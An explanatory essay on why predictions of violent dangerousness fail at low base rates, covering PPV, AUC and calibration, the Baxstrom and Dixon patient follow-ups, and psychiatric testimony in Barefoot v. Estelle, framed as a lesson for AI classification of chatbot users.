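# What decades of failed dangerousness prediction teach about AI classification of persons

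## How a prediction of dangerousness is made and how its errors are counted

A prediction of dangerousness is a forecast that a particular person will seriously harm someone within some period. John Monahan's *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, a review from the late 1970s, lists the points at which American law called for such predictions: bail, the transfer of a juvenile to an adult court, sentencing (including the choice between prison and death), parole, and commitment to a mental hospital or release from it. *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (Skeem and Monahan, 2011) adds workplace violence and terrorism to the list. Technology companies now make similar forecasts about the people who use their chatbots.

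The judge, the doctor and the content moderator all face the same question: if nobody steps in, will this person do it? An honest answer would be a probability, but the decision that follows is usually a yes or a no. The judge detains or releases. The moderator calls the police or does not. So somewhere there has to be a line, and people above the line get a flag, which here means any output that marks a person for action, whether it comes from an expert, a formula or an AI system. (A flag that stays on record and follows the person into later decisions is a label.) A yes-or-no forecast can turn out in four ways:

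- True positive: the person gets a flag and would have done the harm.
- False positive: the person gets a flag and would not have done the harm.
- False negative: the person gets no flag and goes on to do the harm.
- True negative: the person gets no flag and does no harm.

How much each error matters depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. The legal scholar Andrew von Hirsch (1972), in *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons*, gives the example of an army that screens recruits. The army can tolerate many false positives because it has other recruits to choose from and rejection does little harm to the people it turns away. False positives matter far more when a state locks people up indefinitely because they were flagged.

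### Three ways of forecasting

Skeem and Monahan split forecasting into four steps: choosing the risk factors, measuring them, combining them, and producing a final estimate. Methods differ in how many of these steps follow rules written in advance.

In clinical judgement the answer is none. A psychiatrist interviews the patient, reads the file and arrives at a view by experience.

An actuarial instrument is a formula that turns recorded facts about a person into a score, based on what happened to earlier people with similar facts. In an early example, the Illinois parole system began using tables of past outcomes in 1933. A "sociologist-actuary" at each prison wrote a report that ended, as von Hirsch describes, with the percentage of the inmate's class that could be expected to violate parole. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide is a well-known modern instrument. Its developers want it to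 replace existing practice altogether, with no further assessment after the score.

Structured professional judgement lies between the two. The expert must rate a set list of risk factors but makes the final judgement personally. With the HCR-20, a widely used list of twenty items, the assessor scores each factor 0, 1 or 2 and then decides how to combine them. The manual advises against simply adding up the scores, because one factor alone can be reason enough to call somebody high-risk. In hybrid methods, a formula combines the factors and a professional then reviews the result in case the person has a rare feature that no formula includes.

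Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish predictions in which a person combines the facts by informal contemplation from those that use a formal procedure, such as an equation. By that test, a machine-learning model is an actuarial method with more inputs. It still learns from the outcomes of earlier people and produces a score. A recent example, *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*, predicts violence by hospital patients with schizophrenia from the records and notes that a ward already keeps.

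Researchers have debated for some seventy years whether experts or formulas predict better, but the arithmetic of error is the same for both. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) derives a limit on how often flags for rare violence can be right, and the limit holds for simple regressions, neural networks and human judgement.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a method is applied to 10,000 people. It flags 70 percent of those who will do the harm, which is its sensitivity, and 15 percent of those who will not, which is its false-positive rate. Both rates are fixed. The base rate is the share of the group that will do the harm within the stated time, and it depends only on the group, not on the method.

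| | Base rate 3 percent | Base rate 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| People who will do the harm | 300 | 3,000 |
| True positives | 210 | 2,100 |
| False negatives | 90 | 900 |
| People who will not do the harm | 9,700 | 7,000 |
| False positives | 1,455 | 1,050 |
| True negatives | 8,245 | 5,950 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 13 percent | about 67 percent |

In the first group, the method flags 210 of the 300 people who will do the harm. It also flags 15 percent of the 9,700 who will not, or 1,455 people. So it flags 1,665 people in all, and only about one in eight of them will do the harm. This share is called the positive predictive value, or PPV, and it is probably what a judge most wants to know. The same method has a PPV of two in three in the second group, because that group has far fewer harmless people to flag by mistake.

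These counts are an instance of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The top line is the true flags, and the bottom line is all the flags. The theorem is easier to use in odds. Divide the true flags by the false flags, and the expression falls into two parts, one for the group and one for the method:

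odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 70 ÷ 15, or about 4.7. A base rate of 3 percent means odds of 3 to 97. A flag multiplies those odds by 4.7, giving 14 to 97, which is the 13 percent in the table. A base rate of 30 percent means odds of 30 to 70, which a flag raises to 140 to 70, or 2 to 1.

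Running the calculation backwards shows how good a method would have to be. For a flag to be right half the time at a base rate of 3 percent, the likelihood ratio must be at least 97 ÷ 3, or about 32. At a base rate of 1 percent, it must be at least 99. Pollanen puts the ratio for the tools that courts use at roughly 2 to 6. To reach 32, the method in the example would have to cut its false-positive rate from 15 percent to about 2 percent while keeping its 70 percent sensitivity.

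The flag still picks out a group whose risk is about four times the average, and that could well justify an extra visit from a social worker. Detention is harder to justify. Pollanen divides 1 by the PPV to get the "number needed to detain". In the 3 percent group, about eight people would have to be locked up to prevent one of them from doing the harm, assuming detention works every time.

Correct predictions that people will do no harm can make a method look better than it is. In the 3 percent group, almost 99 percent of the people without a flag do no harm, but so do 97 percent of the whole group. Real instruments are also right more often when they predict low risk. The study of hospital patients with schizophrenia cites a review by Fazel and colleagues in which the median PPV was around 41 percent, while more than 90 percent of the low-risk forecasts were correct.

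### Ranking and calibration

Pollanen points out that validation studies of pretrial tools typically report the AUC and rarely report the PPV at the cutoff that courts use. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cutoff. *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* explains it more simply as the chance that a randomly chosen offender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-offender. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

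AUC does not reflect how rare the harm is, because it always compares one person who does the harm with one who does not, even though the real group may have 32 harmless people for every dangerous one. If the flag in the example is treated as a score with only two values and ties count as half, its AUC is about 0.78 at both base rates, yet 13 percent of the people flagged do the harm in one group and 67 percent in the other. In a similar example from Pollanen, a model with an AUC of 0.70 has a PPV of about 70 percent when half the group will do the harm, about 25 percent when a tenth will, and about 10 percent when 3 percent will. *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment*, a critique of structured tools, objects that the rest of medicine rarely uses AUC and normally relies on PPV. AUC is still useful for comparing how well two instruments rank the same people.

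A forecaster is well calibrated if, of the people given a 20 percent chance of doing harm, about 20 in 100 do it. Weather forecasting is the standard example of success, since it rains about 70 percent of the time when meteorologists announce a 70 percent chance. But a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing nothing about individuals. Somebody who gave every person in the first group a 3 percent chance would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell any two of them apart. A scale could also rank everyone in the right order and still attach probabilities that are ten times too high.

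Recalibration, the usual repair for a model with misleading probabilities, therefore does not help with false positives. It changes the probabilities but leaves people in the same order. The same people stay above the cutoff, so the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and their ratio do not change, as Pollanen proves. Recalibration only makes the probability attached to a flag more accurate, and many flags come with no probability. *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* criticizes pretrial instruments for labeling people at risk of violence without giving judges any sense of how likely violence is. A judge who sees only the words "high risk" may well imagine a probability far above 13 percent.

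Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in 2007 that the margins of error around an individual's risk are so wide that using group figures to make predictions about individuals is "virtually meaningless". Skeem and Monahan disagree, and borrow an example from Grove and Meehl. A prisoner forced to play Russian roulette may choose between a revolver with one live round and a revolver with five. The odds matter to the prisoner even though there will be only one shot. Skeem and Monahan seem right. If the objection worked, it would apply equally to a psychiatrist's opinion, which also has to rest on experience of other people. But their argument doesn't raise the PPV, which is still only 13 percent.

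### Meehl and Rosen on base rates

Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen were the first in psychology to state the problem clearly, in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). Psychologists at the time were producing many tests and cutoff scores for sorting patients. Meehl and Rosen proposed that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than one could make from the base rates alone. For most published tests, nobody could tell whether this was so, because base rates were "virtually never reported".

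The standard is hard to meet when the base rate is low. In the 3 percent group, the method in the example classifies 8,455 of 10,000 people correctly (210 true positives and 8,245 true negatives), while flagging nobody would classify 9,700 correctly. In the 30 percent group, the method classifies 8,050 correctly, compared with 7,000 for flagging nobody. A method is more accurate than flagging nobody only when its true positives outnumber its false positives, which means its PPV is above one half.

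Meehl and Rosen also noticed that psychologists tended to treat the sensitivity of a sign as if it were its predictive accuracy, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later study of the same habit. A psychologist would learn that 70 percent of violent patients show the sign and conclude that a patient with the sign has a 70 percent chance of being violent. Outside psychology, *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found some degree of base-rate neglect in many surgeons' answers to test cases. In one of its examples, a wrist fracture has a prior probability of 5 percent, and the scan detects 85 percent of fractures but is wrongly positive in a quarter of healthy wrists. A positive result therefore raises the probability of a fracture only to about 15 percent.

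Rosen had worked through a case of his own a year earlier, in 1954, which von Hirsch later applied to crime. He imagined 12,000 mental patients, of whom 40 would kill themselves, and a test that correctly classified 75 percent of both the suicidal and the non-suicidal patients. It would flag 30 of the 40 suicidal patients, along with 2,990 non-suicidal ones. Rosen then tried a stricter cutoff that cleared 90 percent of the non-suicidal patients and assumed, generously in his view, that the test would still find 60 percent of the suicidal ones. That gave 24 correct flags and 1,196 false ones. At a cutoff strict enough to clear 99.5 percent of the non-suicidal patients, he estimated that the test would find one suicidal patient and raise 60 false alarms. Raising the cutoff reduced the number of false flags, but most flags were still wrong, and the strictest cutoff missed 39 of the 40 suicidal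 patients.

An obvious objection to the 1955 standard is that it counts a missed killing and a needless detention as one error each. A hospital that flags nobody may be right 97 percent of the time, but it prevents no violence. The same objection applies to *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools*, which argues that a pretrial tool built purely for accuracy would predict that every defendant is unlikely to be violent. The law professor Alan Dershowitz, writing in The New York Review of Books in March 1969, accepted that somebody has to decide how many people may be wrongly confined to prevent a given number of violent acts. He thought the tolerable number should be lower for purse-snatching than for murder, and lower again if the wait for trial is long. Von Hirsch rejected any such trade-off where confinement is at stake. He argued that nobody would accept a weaker standard of proof in criminal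 trials just because it convicted more guilty people than innocent ones, and that a harmless person in preventive confinement is in the same position as an innocent person in prison. Counting errors cannot settle this moral disagreement, but both men needed the counts to state their positions.

### What counts as the harm

A base rate depends on which acts are counted and how long people are followed. Monahan describes one attempt to predict "assaultive behavior" in which 16 percent of the people flagged went on to commit homicide, assault or rape. Counting other sex offences and kidnapping raised the figure to 22.6 percent, and also including robbery, weapon offences and disturbing the peace raised it to 53 percent. The forecasts were the same, but the definition now included behaviour that few people would call violent. Longer follow-up also raises the figure, since each person has more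 time to commit one of the counted acts.

A study of young offenders in California in the 1960s shows how hard it is to avoid false positives when violence is rare. By von Hirsch's account, only 2.4 percent returned to custody for a violent offence within 15 months of release, even though almost a quarter had a violent record. A psychologist who worked with the data projected a formula that would identify about half of the violent offenders, with eight false positives for every true positive. Counting every parole violation would have raised the base rate to 39.9 percent, but most of those violations could not justify long confinement. Concentrating on high-risk subgroups did not help much either. The most violent subgroup, youths whom staff had sent to a psychiatrist because of their potential for violence, had a rate of 6.2 percent and accounted for only 15 percent of the violence.

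Follow-up studies mostly count arrests or convictions, so some people recorded as false positives had probably hurt somebody without getting caught. A survey in eight American cities that Monahan cites found that victims reported only 40 to 50 percent of violent crimes to the police. Police made an arrest in only 27 percent of the robberies they did hear about. But an arrest is not proof of violence, and Pollanen warns that arrest figures partly measure how closely the police watch a neighbourhood.

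The older studies also use "false positives" in a different sense from the "false-positive rate" in the formulas above. When Monahan's review lists 86 percent "false positives" for a study, 86 of every 100 flagged people did not do the harm, which is a PPV of 14 percent. The false-positive rate is the percentage of all harmless people whom the method flagged.

### The hidden false positive

All of these calculations assume that somebody can count the false positives, the people flagged as dangerous who would not have done the harm. In practice this is the hardest number to get, because the flag usually leads to an intervention that prevents anyone from finding out what the person would have done. A man whom the state detains as dangerous cannot show that he would have been harmless at home. False negatives are more visible, because newspapers report it when a man the state has released kills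 someone.

Dershowitz thought the most serious danger of preventive detention was that it "always seems to be working well, even when it is performing dismally". Psychiatrists almost always learn when they have wrongly predicted safety but almost never when they have wrongly predicted violence, so they naturally learn to keep people confined when in doubt. Von Hirsch added that officials risk much less by confining a harmless person than by freeing a killer. As a result, he argued, all the evidence of error concerns people wrongly judged safe, and each new scandal is a reason to confine more people. Monahan puts the lack of feedback first among seven likely reasons why forecasters predict too much violence. Another is that a prediction of violence was sometimes the only way to get a patient treated against the patient's will.

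Experience does not correct this. Dershowitz recalls an experiment in which the psychologist Thorndike had a blindfolded student throw darts at a board and never told him whether he had hit it. The student's aim did not improve with practice.

A comparison occasionally gives some evidence about false positives. Dershowitz reports a study of two trial judges in Washington, one strict and one lenient. The strict judge detained 144 of 285 defendants and the lenient one 46 of 226. Of the defendants they released, 12 of the strict judge's and 16 of the lenient judge's faced new charges before trial, about 9 percent in both cases. The strict judge had detained nearly a hundred more people, but those released were hardly any safer as a group. Two judges are a small sample and their defendants may have differed, but this is roughly what one would expect if most of the extra detentions were false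 positives.

A proper test would require releasing people whom the forecasters wanted to hold. Dershowitz proposed letting judges choose whom to detain, then releasing a random half of those people and tracking what they did. Von Hirsch objected that violence is so rare that many people would have to be released for the results to mean anything, and that the experiment would be unfair to those who stayed detained. Outcomes are much easier to collect for people whom judges chose to release, but these data omit the people judges detained, who presumably worried them most. Pollanen calls this the strongest objection to his own analysis, but answers that the resulting error in the base rate would have to be enormous to matter. If the true base rate were 6 percent instead of 3, a flag would still need a likelihood ratio of about 16 to be right half the time.

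Court-ordered releases are valuable because they come close to an experiment that nobody would authorise. When a court frees a whole group on legal grounds, experts have no say in who leaves, so even the people they most wanted to keep are released. Researchers can then follow the group and count how many predictions were wrong. The first large opportunity came in 1966, when the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of Johnnie Baxstrom, whom New York had kept in a hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ran out.

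## The Baxstrom and Dixon patients: people held as dangerous and then released

Baxstrom was 41 when police in Rochester, New York, arrested him for assault in October 1958. He went to prison on a sentence of no more than three years. In June 1961 the state declared him mentally ill and moved him to Dannemora, a mental hospital that the prison authorities ran for convicted felons. When his sentence ended that December, the state kept him there. The sociologist Henry Steadman writes in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (1973) that state psychiatrists thought Baxstrom too dangerous for a civil hospital (an ordinary public mental hospital).

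The hearing that allowed the state to keep Baxstrom had little to do with danger. According to *Baxstrom v. Herold*, two physicians certified that he was still mentally ill and needed hospital care. Baxstrom appeared alone and had a brief chance to ask questions. Neither the judge nor Dannemora's assistant director objected to moving him to a civil hospital, but the judge had no power to order the move. In February 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York had denied Baxstrom equal protection of the laws, because other people facing civil commitment could have a jury review the decision and could not be put in a prison-run hospital unless a court found them dangerously mentally ill. A jury soon decided that Baxstrom did not need to stay in hospital. He left in May 1966 and died the next month during epileptic seizures.

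Between March and August 1966, New York moved 967 other patients from Dannemora and its sister hospital, Matteawan, to 18 civil hospitals. According to Steadman's lecture *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence* (2000), two psychiatrists had signed court papers for each patient stating that the person was mentally ill and dangerous. The civil hospitals expected trouble, so they set up secure wards and taught their staff judo. Monahan calls these precautions largely unnecessary. *Operation Baxstrom After One Year* reported that many of the patients were living on open wards, more than 200 had gone home, and only seven had proved too dangerous for a civil hospital.

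Steadman's team began a longer follow-up in 1970. They coded the records of 246 patients, about a fifth of the men and all 47 women, and found that 20 percent had a recorded assault in the first four years, in hospital or outside. Only 26 of the 967 patients, or 3 percent, returned to a hospital for the criminally insane. In the sample, 121 patients spent time in the community, on average nearly two and a half years. Police arrested 21 of them and courts convicted nine, mostly of misdemeanours. By Monahan's count, only one of those convictions was for violence. So the psychiatrists were wrong about four patients in five if every recorded assault counts, and about many more under a stricter definition.

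### The Legal Dangerousness Scale

Steadman also looked for information in the records that could have identified the violent minority in advance. His Legal Dangerousness Scale scores a person's criminal past from 0 to 15, based on whether they have a juvenile record, how many times they have been locked up before, whether they have been convicted of a violent crime, and how serious their latest offence was. The 26 patients who went back to secure hospitals averaged 9.2, compared with 6.0 for all the men. They were also younger, averaging 33 years old compared with 47. But more than 90 percent of the patients who scored 9 or higher never went back, so a high score was weak evidence that any one patient would return.

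Adding age to the score improved the predictions. In work that Monahan describes, Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza picked out patients who were under 50 and scored at least 5. Of 98 released patients, 36 met both conditions. Eleven of these 36 were later violent and 25 were not. Three of the other 62 were also violent. The rule therefore had a sensitivity of 79 percent and a false-positive rate of 30 percent. This is respectable, but the researchers had chosen the cutoffs by looking at the same patients' outcomes, so the rule would probably have done worse on new patients.

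Even so, the rule makes 28 mistakes: 25 false positives and three false negatives. Predicting that nobody would be violent makes only 14. Cocozza and Steadman concluded that the best strategy was still to predict that none of the patients would be dangerous. Their conclusion follows Meehl and Rosen's standard, which weighs a missed assault and a needless detention equally. Someone who cared only about preventing violence could reply that holding the 36 patients the rule flagged would have stopped 11 of the 14 violent ones, though it would also have meant holding 25 people who did no recorded harm.

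### Dixon and the other early studies

The ruling encouraged a similar group of patients in Pennsylvania to go to court, and in 1971 they won their release in *Dixon v. Attorney General of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*. Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby, who later published *The Criminally Insane* (1979), followed 438 of them. Monahan reports that 14 percent were known to have injured someone within four years.

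Monahan's review lists these two follow-ups with six other results from the early and middle 1970s. The last column gives the share of flagged people who, according to the records, did not do the predicted harm.

| Study | People flagged | Follow-up | What counted | Flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxstrom patients, New York | 967 | 4 years | Any assault | 80 percent |
| Dixon patients, Pennsylvania | 438 | 4 years | Injuring another person | 86 percent |
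| Kozol and colleagues, offenders | 49 | 5 years | Serious assault | 65 percent |
| Patuxent Institution, Maryland | 286 | 3 years | Any offence | 54 to 61 percent |
| Defendants unfit for trial, New York | 96 | 3 years | Arrest for a violent crime | 86 percent |
| Wenk and colleagues, parolees scored by formula | Not reported | Not reported | Violent act | 86 percent |
| Wenk and colleagues, parolees sorted by case file | 1,630 | 1 year | Violent crime | 99.7 percent |
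| Wenk and colleagues, young offenders | 104 | 15 months | Violent offence | 94 percent |

Harry Kozol's team made the most thorough assessments, examining almost 600 offenders over ten years. Each offender saw at least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker, took a battery of tests, and had a full case history on file. Two out of three of the team's predictions of danger were still wrong.

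The three results from Ernst Wenk's group come from California, and the last is the study of young offenders described in the previous section. In the study with the worst figure, prison staff used case histories and psychiatric reports to sort more than 7,000 parolees, and placed about one in five in a "potentially aggressive" category. In the following year, 3.1 per 1,000 parolees in that category committed a violent crime, compared with 2.8 per 1,000 of the rest. Violence was so rare that even a good method would have produced mostly false positives. But this method hardly distinguished the parolees who became violent from the others, since the two rates were nearly equal.

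Patuxent has the best figure in the table, but it used the loosest definition of harm. Maryland opened the institution in 1955 for "defective delinquents", repeat offenders whom it considered dangerous and emotionally or intellectually abnormal. Jonas Rappeport's *Patuxent Revisited* describes their terms as "sentences of one minute to life". Courts released 286 of them against the staff's advice, and about 44 percent were convicted again within three years. The Patuxent Institution's *Maryland's Defective Delinquent Statute* (1973) counted a conviction for any new offence as a failure, whether the man had killed someone or got three years for shoplifting.

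The same report says that courts had refused to commit another 156 men whom the staff wanted to hold, and that 81 percent of those men later had a new conviction. The institution presented this as evidence that its treatment worked on the others. It could equally be evidence that the staff had recognised persistent offenders. However, the report also gives 65 percent as the usual national rate for adult offenders, and none of these figures is about violence.

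Monahan summed up the field in a 1981 monograph, *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*. He wrote that the best research showed psychiatrists and psychologists to be "accurate in no more than one out of three predictions of violent behavior". He limited this to forecasts over several years about people in institutions who had been violent before and had a diagnosis of mental illness. Judges and lawyers repeated the one-in-three figure without these limits, and it was soon cited in a death-penalty case before the Supreme Court.

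### Objections to the early studies

Steadman warned against generalising from the Baxstrom patients. They had spent an average of 14 continuous years in hospitals for the criminally insane, and most were middle-aged when they left. People tend to become less violent as they age, so a psychiatrist who had called one of these men dangerous at 33 might have been right at the time.

It is also unclear how far anyone had made a fresh prediction. According to the certificates at Baxstrom's hearing, he was ill and needed care, and the hospital's representative was content to see him go elsewhere. Steadman calls the predictions in these cases "implicit", because he inferred them from the patients' supposed unfitness for a civil hospital. Douglas Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, similarly complains that, for several of the early studies, Monahan treated a clinician's advice against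 release as a prediction of violence, when it was only a recommendation. The Baxstrom results may therefore be better evidence about labels that doctors renewed by routine than about what a psychiatrist can learn from a careful examination. That hardly excuses the labels, since New York had been holding people on them for years.

The study of defendants unfit for trial is less open to both objections. From 1971 New York law required two psychiatrists to report whether each unfit defendant charged with a felony was dangerous, so the predictions were explicit and recent. The law defined a dangerous person, roughly, as one whose presence was dangerous to the safety of others, a definition Steadman called tautological. He put the men's average age at 30. Cocozza and Steadman followed 256 defendants, of whom the psychiatrists had called 60 percent dangerous. In hospital, 42 percent of the "dangerous"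 group were assaultive, compared with 36 percent of the others, a difference too small to mean much. After release, police arrested 14 percent of the "dangerous" group for a violent crime and 16 percent of the others. Cocozza and Steadman took this as proof of "the inability of psychiatrists or of anyone else to accurately predict dangerousness". Their results don't justify the claim about "anyone else", since they had tested only psychiatrists applying one vague statute. But the predictions were no better with younger patients and fresh examinations.

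Arrests alone are a poor guide to violence because they miss some of it. Monahan thought that many supposed false positives might be "leading active careers in violent crime". Of the 14 released Baxstrom patients whom Cocozza and Steadman classed as violent, seven had gone back to hospital for what they did and never appeared in the arrest figures. Half of the Baxstrom patients also stayed in civil hospitals throughout the four years, where they had less opportunity to hurt anyone outside.

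Unrecorded violence matters more for some studies than for others. Most of the people Kozol flagged as dangerous would have been flagged correctly if the true number of violent people among them was about one and a half times the recorded number, which is quite possible. The true number would have to be two and a half times the recorded number for the Baxstrom patients, and more than three and a half times for the Dixon patients. The claim that two out of three predictions were wrong is therefore less certain than it sounds, but the claim that New York and Pennsylvania were holding many harmless people is fairly safe.

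### Mossman's defence of the clinicians

Mossman, a psychiatrist, accepts the counts but thinks people drew the wrong conclusion from them. He compares the predictions to an airport metal detector that sounds for 99.9 percent of armed passengers and stays silent for 90 percent of unarmed ones. If one passenger in a thousand carries a weapon, then among a million passengers the alarm sounds for 999 armed people and 99,900 unarmed ones. Ninety-nine percent of the alarms are false because weapons are rare, yet few people would call the detector inaccurate.

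Mossman separated the clinicians' skill from the base rate. Four of the studies in Monahan's 1981 monograph had enough data on both flagged and unflagged people for him to estimate an AUC. The AUC was 0.48 for the defendants unfit for trial, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.76 for Kozol's offenders. For Patuxent, he got 0.82 from the institution's figures but 0.58 from a later analysis by Steadman. The average was 0.67, which is better than chance.

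In Kozol's study, only 11 percent of the 435 offenders whom the team followed were violent, compared with 35 percent of those it had flagged as dangerous. This implies a likelihood ratio of a little over 4, well within the range of 2 to 6 for the tools that courts use today. The team's predictions were clearly better than chance, but about 31 of the roughly 48 violent offenders were among the 386 people it had judged safe.

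The high Patuxent figure deserves less trust because of its comparison group, 135 men whom the staff had recommended for release. Only 7 percent of them had a new conviction, but they had all already completed three years on parole. Anyone who returned to crime during that time presumably lost the staff's recommendation, so the group was partly selected for not reoffending.

Mossman could not include the Baxstrom patients, but we can roughly calculate how accurate the psychiatrists were. In the two years before the ruling, they had approved 359 other patients for transfer from the same hospitals. Over four years, 6 percent of these patients had a recorded assault, compared with 20 percent of the Baxstrom patients. The approved patients were at least ten years older on average and more of them died, which probably explains part of the gap. If we ignore these differences and pool the two groups,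 the psychiatrists had held back about 90 percent of the patients who became assaultive and about 70 percent of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. The first figure is high largely because they held back nearly three-quarters of all the patients.

The metal detector comparison is a good answer to the claim that clinicians know nothing, but a weaker defence of what hospitals did with their forecasts. Mossman points out that a false alarm at an airport is a minor inconvenience, quickly settled by a second check. The Baxstrom patients had waited 14 years for a second check.

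Mossman also doubts that better accuracy would help doctors much. He imagines an instrument with an AUC of 0.83 and a ward of 320 patients, a quarter of whom will be seriously violent. The instrument flags 120 patients, of whom half are violent, and clears 200, of whom about a tenth are violent. Few doctors would ignore a one-in-ten chance of serious violence, so most would take precautions with both groups. Mossman concludes that doctors should give treatment because the patient needs it, and regard any reduction in violence as a side effect.

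### From dangerousness to risk

By 2000 Steadman thought that early researchers had asked their question in the wrong form. In the 1970s judges wanted to know whether a man was dangerous, as if dangerousness were a trait that a person either had or lacked, and researchers copied them by counting how many of the people called dangerous turned out to be violent.

Steadman's replacement has three parts: the risk factors, the type and amount of harm, and the risk level, meaning the probability of that harm. The probability can change over time. It is a clinician's estimate of how a person's history and condition will interact with future circumstances, so it is not a trait of the person as height is. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh extended this idea with conditional forecasts, which might give one probability if the patient stays sober and another if not. These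 forecasts suit graded responses, such as closer supervision in the community, better than a choice between confinement and release. Clinicians also have to redo them when circumstances change, which nobody had done properly for the Baxstrom patients. Steadman's own MacArthur study of discharged patients adopted this approach.

Meanwhile, the law had come to depend more on prediction. In 1972 a federal court in Wisconsin decided, in *Lessard v. Schmidt*, that danger to others was the only acceptable ground for committing someone against their will. The patients' lawyer told Steadman a few years later that his side had wanted this standard partly because they knew no evidence was good enough to meet it. In 1974 a task force of the American Psychiatric Association agreed that psychiatric expertise in predicting dangerousness "is not established". Courts still asked psychiatrists for predictions.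 Steadman was confident that researchers had stopped treating dangerousness as a yes-or-no question, but he was not at all sure how much the thinking of judges had changed, since they still had to reach a final decision.

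## Psychiatric forecasts in Texas death-penalty trials

Texas has required capital juries to give a yes-or-no forecast of dangerousness since 1973. The year before, the Supreme Court had struck down the death penalty as states then applied it, because juries imposed it arbitrarily. Most states responded with laws that let jurors weigh the crime and the defendant's past, but Texas required jurors who had convicted someone of capital murder to decide whether there was "a probability" that the defendant would commit further violent crimes "that would constitute a continuing threat to society". The prosecution had to prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, and a death sentence required every juror to answer yes.

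Nobody seems to have studied whether jurors could predict dangerousness. In *A Deadly Question* (2016), the journalist Abbie VanSickle reports that Craig Washington, a state representative who watched the committee at work, told her the dangerousness question was "made up out of thin air". Bill Meier, one of the two legislators who came up with it, told her he could not remember the discussion.

Jurors also had to say whether the killing was deliberate and, in some cases, whether the victim had provoked it, but the sentence usually depended on their answer about future danger. *Gazing into the Crystal Ball* (Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen, 1989) cites a count of 15 early trials in which the jury's answers led to a life sentence. All 15 juries had answered no on future danger, and only three had also answered no on deliberateness.

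### Thomas Barefoot's sentencing hearing

In November 1978 a jury in Bell County convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. The same jurors then heard sentencing evidence, which Justice Harry Blackmun describes in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). Barefoot had two convictions for drug offences and two for possessing firearms illegally, but none for violence. He had escaped from a jail in New Mexico, where he faced charges of statutory rape and unlawfully restraining a child. Witnesses from towns in five states said that he had a bad reputation, but they mentioned nothing specific he had done.

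Testimony from two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson, took up more than half of the hearing. Neither had examined Barefoot or asked to. The prosecutor described a hypothetical man with Barefoot's convictions, reputation and escape who had committed this murder, and asked each psychiatrist what such a man would do next. Holbrook diagnosed a "criminal sociopath" whom no known treatment could change. He said "within reasonable psychiatric certainty" that there was a probability of continuing violence. Grigson placed Barefoot "above ten" on a ten-point scale of sociopathy and put the chance of further violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". Both said their forecasts would also hold in prison.

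Barefoot's lawyer questioned both psychiatrists, Holbrook and Grigson, about the research on failed predictions of dangerousness. Holbrook knew many of the studies but disagreed with their conclusions. Grigson did not know most of them, and told the jury that only a "small minority group" of psychiatrists accepted such findings and that the American Psychiatric Association did not. But a task force of the association had said in 1974 that psychiatrists had no established expertise in predicting dangerousness. After deliberating for an hour, the jurors found a probability that Barefoot would commit further violent crimes.

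### The Supreme Court's faith in cross-examination

The American Psychiatric Association supported Barefoot in the Supreme Court. In its brief, the association called the unreliability of long-term forecasts "an established fact within the profession" and estimated that two in three predictions of violence were wrong, in line with Monahan's one-in-three figure. It also said that a layperson with the relevant statistics could do at least as well as a psychiatrist. The association's ethical rules barred members from giving a professional opinion on anyone they had not examined.

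The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the death sentence. Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that excluding psychiatrists would be "somewhat like asking us to disinvent the wheel". The Court had approved the Texas question in *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), partly because judges and parole boards routinely make similar predictions. White argued that if jurors could forecast danger, it made little sense to say that psychiatrists alone knew too little to testify. He also noted that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time".

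White's main answer was that a trial would expose bad forecasts. The defence could cross-examine the state's experts and call its own, and an expert who claimed certainty would be especially easy to discredit. At a later hearing, the psychiatrist Fred Fason had said that a hospital would dismiss a doctor for arrogance if he claimed to be 100 percent sure about a patient he had never examined. Barefoot's lawyers could have called a witness like him but called no expert, which was a real gap in the defence, though Texas law provided only $500 for investigation and expert witnesses for a poor defendant.

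Blackmun thought that evidence "wrong two times out of three" might be tolerable in a lawsuit over money but not when a life was at stake. Experienced lie-detector examiners were right 80 to 90 percent of the time, by a conservative estimate, yet courts almost always excluded their results for fear that jurors would overrate them.

He also explained that cross-examination might fail because psychiatrists' stated reasons are not always what drives their forecasts. When Cocozza and Steadman studied defendants unfit for trial, the criminal charge was the only factor statistically related to a prediction of violence. The psychiatrists mentioned the charge in only a third of cases and most often cited "delusional or impaired thinking". A lawyer who disputed the delusions would have left the influence of the charge unchallenged.

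A rival expert might not help much either. No honest psychiatrist can promise that a murderer will be harmless, so the defence witness can say only that nobody knows. Jurors who must answer yes or no will be tempted to believe the expert who gives them an answer. Barefoot's trial supports this account more than it supports Justice White's. Barefoot's lawyer raised the research, and Grigson dismissed it with a false statement about his own profession.

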